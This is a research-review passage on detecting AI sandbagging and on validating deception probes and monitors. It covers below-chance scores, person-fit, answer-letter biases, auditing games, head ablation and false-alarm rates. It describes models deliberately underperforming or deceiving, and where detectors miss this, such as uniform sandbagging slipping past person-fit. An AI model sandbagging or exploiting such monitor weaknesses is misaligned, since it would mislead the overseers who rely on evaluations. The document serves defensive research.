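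A score well below chance is strong evidence that a model is not merely guessing, but a score at chance is only weak evidence that it is answering honestly. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions, knows 80 of the answers and guesses the other 20, getting 5 right. If it deliberately answers 60 of the 80 wrongly, it scores 25, the expected score from guessing every answer.

People sandbag too. Malingerers don't always score significantly below chance, although a clinical review, *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, calls such a score the "*sine qua non* indicator for malingering". Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that tests for below-chance scores caught only 40–60% of people told to malinger in laboratory studies, while clearing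 about 95% of genuine cases. Nearly half of the malingerers deliberately mixed right and wrong answers.

Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs in 73 people who used this strategy to feign red-green colour blindness. On a standard test, the number of right answers hardly distinguished them from simulated guessers (AUROC 0.53). But people trying to look random tend to switch between right and wrong answers too often, and counting the switches raised the AUROC to 0.69. Language models may not switch too often in the same way, so this sign may not carry over to them.

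A score below chance can also have an innocent cause. The hearing-test paper *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* notes that such a score may reflect a technical or procedural error. For example, an answer key shifted by one row would give a knowledgeable and honest model a terrible score. Honest misconceptions could do the same on a test full of questions where a popular answer is wrong. The calculation assumes that an ignorant respondent is no more likely to pick a wrong option than any other, which may not hold for models that have learned human myths.

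### Worse on the easy questions

Honest performance normally falls as questions get harder, but Orthey and colleagues cite earlier work in which malingerers scored below chance on easy questions and closer to chance on hard ones. This makes sense because people can reliably avoid the right answer only when they know it.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this pattern in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They gave four models a reason to answer incorrectly and told them to do so. The models' accuracies can be calculated from the gains the study reports for various ways of restoring their performance. Guessing would give about 25% accuracy on each test.

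| Model | Grade-school science | General knowledge | Hazardous science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 16.5% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.8% | 27.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.5% | 47.3% | 48.8% |

Llama, Mistral and Qwen did worst on the grade-school test, which is the easiest of the three, and ignorance can't explain that. A test of general knowledge alone would have exposed only Llama, because Mistral and Qwen scored near chance on it. GPT-OSS stayed well above chance on all three tests, perhaps because it only partly followed the instruction.

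*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a more general version of this idea, called person-fit. The method estimates how likely a model of a given ability is to get each item right, and then checks whether the actual pattern of results is plausible. A common measure starts from the log-likelihood

ℓ = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the probability of a right answer. Suppose that P is 0.9 for an easy question and 0.2 for a hard one. Getting only the easy one right gives ℓ = −0.33, while getting only the hard one right gives −3.91. Researchers then standardise ℓ so that they can compare models of different ability.

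At a threshold that flags 10% of genuine models, person-fit detected selective sandbagging but largely missed uniform sandbagging. A model that lowers its performance evenly produces a pattern of errors that is plausible for a weaker model. Comparing it with its own genuine results would reveal the drop, but an evaluator who suspects sandbagging may not have any.

The order of the errors may also help distinguish sandbagging from honest error. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) models an agent that earns rewards for dangerous actions but loses its future rewards if its total danger score reaches a limit. In simulations with a lenient limit, the best strategy was to take the most dangerous action for the first 5 to 10 of 50 rounds and then switch to mostly safer ones. An incompetent agent would have no reason to make that switch as it approached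 the limit. Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores, but they tried it on simulated agents, not language models.

### Choosing a letter instead of a wrong answer

Two studies from April 2026 tested whether small language models told to underperform avoid the right answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* gave three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters 2,000 questions in four subjects, each with ten options. The prompt told them to deliberately perform like a much weaker model. Accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing in all 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest was 15.6%.

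Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama 3 8B followed it, but mainly by choosing options E and F more often. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

A more precise instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct, reduced accuracy on economics to 2.4% for Qwen and 3.0% for Phi. These two models could avoid right answers, but a general request to do badly didn't make them do so. Llama's accuracy stayed above 10% even with the precise instruction.

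In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the wrong options at E and F were unusually tempting by rotating the options so that every answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. Its accuracy after the rotation was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall under an honest prompt.

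The preference was not a fixed rule. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of a purely positional strategy. Its choices also depended on which answer was right. It chose E on 72.1% of the questions where E was right, compared with about half of all questions. A model avoiding right answers would have chosen E less often when E was right.

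These results would be a trap for anyone training a probe. Suppose that half of the sandbagged answers are E, compared with a tenth of the honest ones. A detector that checks only for the letter E would have an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 0.5 − 0.1) = 0.70

A probe that reads the activations just before the answer could learn the same shortcut, because those activations already contain information about the coming letter. It would then flag honest answers of E and miss sandbagging by a model that favours another letter. Rotating the options wouldn't fix this, since Llama's preference survived the rotation. The researcher would have to select examples so that each letter is equally common in both classes, and also stop the probe from detecting the instruction to underperform.

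Cacioli suggests treating the concentration of answers on a few letters as a warning sign in its own right. It is easy to measure and doesn't require access to activations. But its false positive rate is unknown, and earlier research has found that models also choose certain positions more often when they are genuinely uncertain. A model that sandbagged by avoiding right answers might not show this preference.

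### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A secret key restored their performance, which proved they had the ability. The other team had to find these two models without knowing how they were trained.

When the auditors could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, they classified only one of the five models correctly and gave all three honest ones at least a 90% chance of sandbagging. One of the honest models was simply weak, and its real limitations looked suspicious because the auditors expected it to be more capable. Changing the prompt did little to help them tell inability from deliberate underperformance. They tried many prompts, including some that shouldn't help an honest model, such as Bible verses, but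 the honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones.

The auditors' deception probes closely resembled the standard probe. Scores were clearly higher on the model that underperformed across many tests than on the same model with its ability unlocked, or on the model it was made from. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for whether the answers were correct, so the probes weren't just detecting mistakes. The auditors still didn't trust the scores enough to act on them.

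Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) was an exception, as the probe tended to give this model higher deception scores when it played correctly than when it blundered deliberately. The probe may detect a general state that lasts throughout the test, rather than the decision to make a particular bad move. A bad move also doesn't require a false statement, so a probe trained on statements may have little to detect. Either way, a probe that correctly flags a model as suspicious may not distinguish the model's deliberate errors from its honest ones.

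The probes also failed on the other underperforming model, where scores were no higher during sandbagging than with the ability unlocked. Harmless writing habits triggered some false alarms. One honest model's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried other methods that use a model's internals, this time knowing which models were underperforming.

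| Method | Signs of sandbagging | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed sandbagging | Higher scores on the broad underperformer in some tests | Missed it on a reasoning test and missed the other model |
| SAE features | Features for errors, hedging and refusal among the most active | One feature tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly, and an ordinary model also had a prominent refusal feature |
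| Random noise in the weights | Best accuracy averaged 1.09 times the usual level on sandbagged tasks | The same ratio was 1.04 on other tasks, with much overlap |

The specialised probe did no better than the general one. That is a little surprising, since Anthropic's detectors for other lies had almost never caught sandbagging.

Training worked best, and fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models. With this method, the auditors identified one of the two, but they classified only two of the five models correctly. The training also raised one honest model's score on a difficult science test by 10 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using training to remove possible sandbagging, because this doesn't require establishing whether it was there.

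The models that Taylor and colleagues trained to sandbag may be easier or harder to catch than models that sandbag without such training. Because the training instilled the behaviour directly, it may be more automatic than planned, and a deception probe might detect little. How a model came to sandbag does seem to affect detection. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a direction in activations that detects sandbagging across datasets but not across the mechanisms that produce it.

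### Switching off the heads that change most

In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues restored suppressed ability without retraining the model. They gave each model the same questions under an honest prompt and a sandbagging prompt, and recorded the output of every attention head just before the answer. They measured which heads varied together from question to question and sorted them into groups. In all four models, heads had fewer strong connections within their groups under the sandbagging prompt than under the honest one.

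The researchers switched off the heads that had lost the most connections.

| Model under the sandbagging prompt | No change | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, general knowledge | 24.3% | 22.4% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 24B, grade-school science | 16.5% | 14.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, general knowledge | 27.3% | 27.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, grade-school science | 17.8% | 16.9% | 81.5% |

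General-knowledge accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 percentage points in any of the four models. The size of the recovery is less certain. On the full general-knowledge test, Mistral gained only 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured the connections between heads.

The small change in honest accuracy is some evidence that switching off these heads affects sandbagging specifically. It shows that the model can answer without them and suggests that switching them off corrects few honest mistakes. An intervention that simply made the model better at tests would have raised honest accuracy too.

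But the heads may carry any instruction that conflicts with the right answer, not only an instruction to sandbag. If so, switching them off would also restore correct answers when a model is asked to play a flat-earther or to give wrong answers in a game. Niyigaba and colleagues tested prompts that asked for random answers or refusals, and these changed the connections much less than sandbagging did. However, they did not report what switching off the heads does under these prompts. Neither kind of prompt reproduces honest inability, in which a model tries to answer and fails.

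The method also compares an honest condition with a sandbagging condition, and an auditor may not have both. For models trained to underperform, the researchers created a substitute for the honest condition by starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to the correct answer. On two such models, the phrase alone gave accuracies of 57.0% and 50.3%. Also switching off the selected heads raised the first by half a percentage point and left the second unchanged.

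### Few probe studies include honest mistakes

Few probe studies from 2026 use honest mistakes as a control, largely because researchers filter them out when establishing what a model believes, as von Klinski and colleagues did. Goyal and colleagues likewise counted a false reply as a lie only if the model otherwise answered that item correctly. This filtering makes the lie labels more reliable, but it leaves open whether a probe would also flag honest mistakes as lies.

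The hint experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closer to separating sandbagging from honest error. The model's neutral answers had to be consistent but did not have to be correct, so the honest examples can include mistakes. Al Zami and colleagues also control for inability by comparing false denials of knowledge with true ones, though they study what a model says about its knowledge rather than wrong answers on a test. Taylor and colleagues compared their underperforming models with a smaller one whose errors were honest, but they had to train a separate probe for each model, so the scores are harder to compare.

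A more direct test would use one model and one probe. Researchers could collect questions that the model consistently gets wrong under a neutral prompt, and others that it gets wrong only when the prompt gives it a reason to underperform. They would need to match the two sets for subject, difficulty and answer letter, and ask both sets under the sandbagging prompt so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the prompt. Matching difficulty would be the hardest part, because the questions a model can't answer are usually harder.

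## Tests that show a detector is specific

The sandbagging test just proposed holds constant whatever could give the answer away, such as the prompt and the answer letter. Researchers can test a deception probe in the same way, but no single test is enough, because each rules out only some explanations of a high score.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher lists the properties that a detector might confuse with its target and makes each one equally common among positive and negative examples. For deception and fiction, there are at least four properties to vary:

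- whether the statement is false
- whether the text is framed as fiction
- whether the prompt asks for a falsehood
- whether the model means to mislead its real audience

The four properties allow 16 combinations, but eight are enough to make the first three properties unrelated to the fourth. In this invented example, a model working for a car dealer has notes showing that a car failed its brake inspection.

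| Response | False | Fiction | Falsehood requested | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a buyer that the brakes failed | No | No | No | No |
| Writes a novelist's scene and decides to include a dealer who lies about the brakes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claims that the brakes passed, in a quiz where the user wants wrong answers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gives a novelist an honest dealer, though the novelist asked for a liar | No | Yes | Yes | No |
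| Tells a buyer that the brakes passed, to win a commission | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Is told to claim a pass, but tells a buyer only that a mechanic checked the brakes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes an advertising story for buyers that mentions the check and omits the result | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is told to claim a pass, and writes an advertising story in which the brakes passed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

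Each of the first three properties is present in two of the four harmless rows and two of the four deceptive ones. If every row has the same number of examples, a detector that reads only one of these properties has an AUROC of 0.5, and no weighted sum of the three reaches an AUROC above 0.56. If the test set contained only the first and fifth rows, the plain lie and the plain honest answer, a detector of false statements would have an AUROC of 1.

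The design controls only for the properties on the list. If every deceptive row mentioned money, a probe could learn to recognise money, so the researcher needs many scenarios besides car sales. Intent is also the one property the researcher can't set directly. A commission gives the model a motive to mislead, but the response may still be honest or mistaken.

*Confidently Deceptive* deals with this by labelling what the model actually did. Its prompts vary whether the answer should be correct and how persuasively the model should deliver it. A second AI model then labels each response as deceptive or not, based on its reasoning and answer. The researchers compare pairs of responses to the same question under different prompts. In some pairs, exactly one response is labelled deceptive. In others, both have the same label, so any consistent difference in the probe's scores has to come from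 the prompt.

The researchers trained the probe to detect deception using activations from when the model was judging a finished response, then applied it to activations from when the model was writing. On GPT-OSS-20B, it ranked the deceptive response higher in 67–68% of the pairs with different labels. But in pairs with the same label, it ranked the response to the more deceptive prompt higher 67–70% of the time. The prompt alone therefore affected the score as much as deception did.

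### The same words in different contexts

A simpler test keeps the model's answer identical and changes only the context that makes it honest or deceptive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used 27 pairs of conversations from an earlier dataset called AI Liar. In each pair, the user's question and the assistant's answer match character for character. Only the system prompt differs, and it contains the information that makes the answer true or deceptive.

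Five probes for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the usual short statements under honest and deceptive system prompts. Four of them scored above 0.95 on the AI Liar pairs, and the best reached 0.992. The answer's length, tone and vocabulary can't explain these scores, because they are the same in both classes.

They could still come from the system prompt, which Jayabahu's probes could detect even from responses that contained no claim that could be a lie. The training examples also differed only in their system prompts, so the test resembles the training data. On role-play scenarios, where paired examples share a prompt but have different answers, the best probe reached only 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this difference in how the pairs were constructed may explain the lower score.

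A researcher therefore needs pairs with identical answers, which rule out cues in the answer, and pairs with identical prompts, which rule out cues in the prompt. The shared-persona test by von Klinski and colleagues uses identical prompts. A detector that passes both kinds of test must use the relation between prompt and answer, though that relation could still be a mere contradiction, as with DolusChat.

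### Near neighbours and new kinds

The negative examples should include the texts most likely to cause false alarms. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing a probe for deceptive intent on outputs that are false but not deceptive, such as hallucinations and sarcasm, and they did this with their own sarcasm and recital sets. The researcher should report results for each kind of negative example separately, because an average over all of them can hide a failure on one kind.

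The sycophancy probes of Bajwa and Poesio show how this can happen. Their positive examples are agreements with false claims. About 29% of the negatives in the training data are genuine agreements, and the rest are not agreements. On a test set with this mix, a detector that recognised only agreement would have an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 1 − 0.29) = 0.855

The best probe scored 0.879 on new arithmetic questions built the same way. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not compare sycophantic agreements with genuine ones, and that the scores may partly measure whether the reply echoes the user. The agreement detector would score 0.5 if sycophantic agreements were compared only with genuine ones.

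These tests also need enough examples. If a probe flags none of 20 stories, its false positive rate on stories could still be 10%, since a probe with that rate would flag none of them about 12% of the time. It takes about 300 stories without a false alarm to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

Near neighbours test only for confusions that someone has already thought of. Researchers can look for others by testing a detector on kinds of deception and subject areas that were left out of its training data. Randomly splitting one dataset won't reveal them, because both parts contain the same shortcuts. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, well above any score on role-play. Researchers should also keep the threshold fixed, to see whether it transfers to the new data.

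A new dataset can be misleadingly easy, however. The probe in *Confidently Deceptive* had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.92–0.96 on two benchmarks and 0.99 or more on a third that was not in its training data. But in the third, the responses labelled deceptive were almost exactly those whose prompts requested a falsehood. The researchers therefore advise readers to rely on the lower figures.

### A classifier that sees only the text

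If the words alone predict the labels, a probe may only be detecting the wording. To check this, a researcher can train an ordinary text classifier on the same examples and labels, without access to activations. Al Zami and colleagues found that in the hardest part of Liars' Bench, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916.

The classifier should be scored separately on the prompt alone, the response alone and both together, to show where the clues are. On the AI Liar pairs, any classifier given only the response would score exactly 0.5, but one given the system prompt might do very well.

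If the text classifier scores well, the probe may be relying on the same words, but the test can't establish whether it is. A poor score is reassuring only if the classifier is capable. One that counts words and ignores their order, for example, would miss a contradiction between two sentences, which a language model could detect.

The two methods also need a fair comparison. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared a compliance probe with a word-counting classifier. The probe's AUROC was 0.952, but the researchers had chosen its layer from 17 candidates and had made no such search for the classifier. After accounting for this, they found no visible advantage for the probe. They conclude that the case for using the probe depends on its cost and on the developer's access to the model.

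### Random labels and random directions

Another worry is that a flexible probe could learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this for probes that read grammatical categories from ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random category, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these categories only by memorising which word has which label. They defined

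selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real categories and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real categories but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real categories was therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

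*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is trivial and unlike natural language, since the best model for it only memorises. The method remains in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property. That conclusion is too strong for deception probes, because a probe that recognised the word "deceptive" in a prompt would also have high selectivity. It would predict the real labels well and random labels badly.

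Deception researchers usually shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which shows how well the whole procedure does when there is nothing to learn. They may also score the test set with random directions, which shows whether almost any direction would separate the classes. The two controls can give very different baselines. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the 95th percentile score was about 0.54 for probes trained on shuffled labels and between 0.75 and 0.87 for random directions.

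Random directions can score this high if one property dominates the activations. Suppose deceptive answers are longer than honest ones and length accounts for most of the variation. Nearly every direction will then pick up length and have an AUROC far from 0.5, above or below depending on the direction's sign. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on a small matched test set. At two layers, the trained probe beat the shuffled labels but not the random directions, and the researchers did not count those results as a signal.

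Choosing a layer also raises the baseline. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* applied the same search over 17 layers to random directions, which averaged about 0.71. But in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline for each experiment, using the same search as for the probe.

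These controls rule out memorisation, lucky searches and test sets that almost any direction can separate. A probe that had learned a confounder would also beat the controls, so they don't rule out confounders.

### Removing a suspected confounder

If a researcher suspects that a probe reads some other property, one option is to remove that property from the activations and test again. For a property with a unit direction c, the new activation is

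h′ = h − (c·h)c

Projecting out a direction c that represents another property sets the activation's component along c to zero. If the probe still separates lies from honest answers, it doesn't depend on that direction. It may still use traces of the property along other directions, or traces that only a non-linear method would find.

A lower score is harder to interpret because deception and fiction may share a component, in which case removing the fiction direction also removes part of the deception signal. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, this reduced the share of lies caught from 57% to 20%, even though the original direction was the one for deception.

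The method also fails when the confounder always coincides with the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The probe was 100% accurate, but each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so it could have recognised the dataset instead. When they subtracted the part of the activations predicted by the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing would give.

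They conclude that format explains the whole separation, but this result doesn't establish that. The dataset and the type of reasoning always coincided, so subtracting everything that the dataset predicted also subtracted everything that the type of reasoning predicted. Suppose that a number in the activations averages 3 for lies and 1 for honest answers, and that all the lies come from one dataset and all the honest answers from another. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves an average of 0 for both, whether the original difference came from lying or from the dataset. The experiment does show that the perfect score was no evidence for separate types of reasoning. Testing whether format explains the whole separation would require examples of each type of reasoning from every dataset.

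### What ablation and steering add

The tests so far measure what a probe can read. To find out whether the model uses the same information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. They can steer the model or remove a direction from its activations (ablation).

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this with a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly, and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the model's answers. The researchers then used an SAE to find which features were responsible, removing 16 of its 16,384 features at a time.

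| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| Close to the probe's direction and with a strong estimated influence on the answer | 12.1% | 5% |
| Contributing most to the probe's score in practice | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's score more than the features in the second row did, but they changed fewer of the model's answers. The features that best match a probe can therefore be a poor guide to what the model uses. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers were not a sign that it had broken down.

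The ablation did not make the model honest either. In a run with 800 statements, removing the features in the second row changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affect the answer, but this experiment doesn't show that they play any part in a decision to deceive.

Interventions also need controls, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model. Sahoo and colleagues steered with their reasoning directions and with 20 random ones of the same strength, and five of the random directions did at least as well. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One draws random directions from the part of the activations that varies most, and the other rebuilds the steering direction after randomly reversing some of its training pairs. Researchers should also measure related behaviours. If steering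 stops a model from lying but also stops it from writing villains, it is not specific to deception. Similarly, steering against sycophancy made one model less likely to agree that the Earth is round.

### Why failed steering does not refute a detector

A probe can read information that later layers don't use. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that a feature may still be useful for detection even if steering with it fails, though the failure weakens causal claims about the feature.

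The best direction for detection can also differ from the best one for steering for purely statistical reasons. Suppose that deceptive texts score 1 point higher than honest ones on one number in the activations and the same on a second. Both numbers contain noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.9. The difference in means is (1, 0), and a probe that reads it has an AUROC of 0.76. But the second number reveals most of the noise in the first, so a better probe subtracts it:

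w = (1, −0.9)

This probe has an AUROC of 0.95. Steering with it would lower the second number, although that number doesn't differ between deceptive and honest texts.

Bajwa and Poesio found a similar split. For deception, logistic regression was the best detector on new data, but steering with difference in means had the larger effect. This steering made the model more inclined to judge a role-play transcript deceptive, but it hardly changed how deceptive the model's own replies were. Steering can also fail because the researcher picked the wrong layer. For sycophancy, detection worked best at layer 19 and steering at layers 6 to 10.

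### Matching claims to evidence

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence about a model's behaviour. Behavioural evidence (level 1) shows what the model does under stated conditions. Functional evidence (level 2) shows that the behaviour has a consistent effect outside the test, such as misleading people, and usually requires human participants. Causal evidence (level 3) shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions and tests of other explanations. Which level applies depends on the claim, and the levels don't have to come in order, so a study can identify a narrow cause without first showing wider harm.

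The scheme needs some adaptation for detectors, because a probe's accuracy is a correlation, and even high accuracy does not reach level 3 by itself.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The probe detects deception | Level 1 evidence that the labelled responses are deceptive, and few errors on near neighbours and new kinds of deception |
| The model represents deception | The same, and scores that follow deception in a crossed design when falsehood, fiction and instructions vary |
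| The model uses this representation to deceive | Level 3 evidence that changing it changes deception predictably, and changes fiction and other neighbours less |
| The deception harms users | Level 2 evidence of the effect on people, which no probe score can supply |

An operator who only wants to send suspicious responses to a reviewer needs the first claim. The third claim matters to a developer who plans to remove deception by editing activations, or who argues that a detector will keep working in new situations because it responds to the cause of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues argue that readers often take terms such as "deception" to imply level 3 when the methods mainly support level 1.

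### Why AUROC is not enough

A detector can pass all these tests and still be useless as a monitor. AUROC is the average share of deceptive examples caught across all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. A monitor may need a false positive rate below 1%, and such rates make up only a hundredth of the range being averaged. A detector that caught nothing at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

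The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* (October 2026) comes close to this extreme. It had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 21 of the 37 deceptive runs (56.8%) at a false positive rate of 2%, and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 41–71% and 10–34%, because there were so few runs.

The two rates also count different things. The researchers counted a hit if the probe fired anywhere in a run, but they set the false positive rate for each harmless turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would give at least one false alarm in

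1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28%

of harmless runs of that length. The true figure may be lower, since false alarms probably cluster in the same runs.

To test this probe, the researchers fed transcripts produced by Gemini models to an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. The results are therefore evidence that a model reading a misleading report can recognise it, which is useful for auditing, but not about the internal state of the model that wrote the report.

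### An invented deployment

The rarity of deception makes false alarms more important still. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive and that a detector catches 95% of these. It flags 1% of ordinary harmless responses and 30% of fiction, which makes up 5% of traffic. In a million responses, we would expect:

| Type of response | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Fiction | 50,000 | 15,000 |
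| Other harmless responses | 949,900 | 9,499 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 24,594 |

Fiction causes about 61% of the false alarms. Only 95 of the 24,594 alarms are real, or about one in 259. A researcher who tested the detector only on ordinary chat would report a false positive rate of 1%, but the actual rate is nearly 2.5%.

Making the detector as reliable on fiction as on other text would remove 14,500 false alarms, but still only about one alarm in 106 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the overall false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500. Few test sets are large enough to measure a rate that low.

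A second check can raise the share of alarms that are real. If a slower reviewer confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real cases and 245 false ones would remain, so roughly one in four would be real. But this assumes that the reviewer is as good at dismissing fiction as other false alarms. A second detector that also mistakes fiction for deception would remove far fewer false alarms.

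### A reporting checklist

A report on a new detector should include:

1. A definition of the target that states whether role-play, misleading truths and requested falsehoods count.
2. How the researchers labelled the examples, and what evidence they have of the model's beliefs and intent.
3. Which other properties varied with the label in the training data, including the prompt, length and format.
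4. The AUROC and false positive rate for each near neighbour separately, with the number of examples.
5. Results on kinds of deception and subject areas absent from the training data, with the probe and threshold kept fixed.
6. Scores for a text-only classifier, shuffled labels and random directions, with the same choice of layers as for the probe.
7. The share of deceptive cases caught at low false positive rates, and whether each rate counts tokens, turns, responses or whole runs.
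8. The expected number of real and false alarms for a stated mix of traffic.
9. For any claim that the model uses what the probe reads, the results of interventions, including failed ones and effects on neighbouring behaviours.
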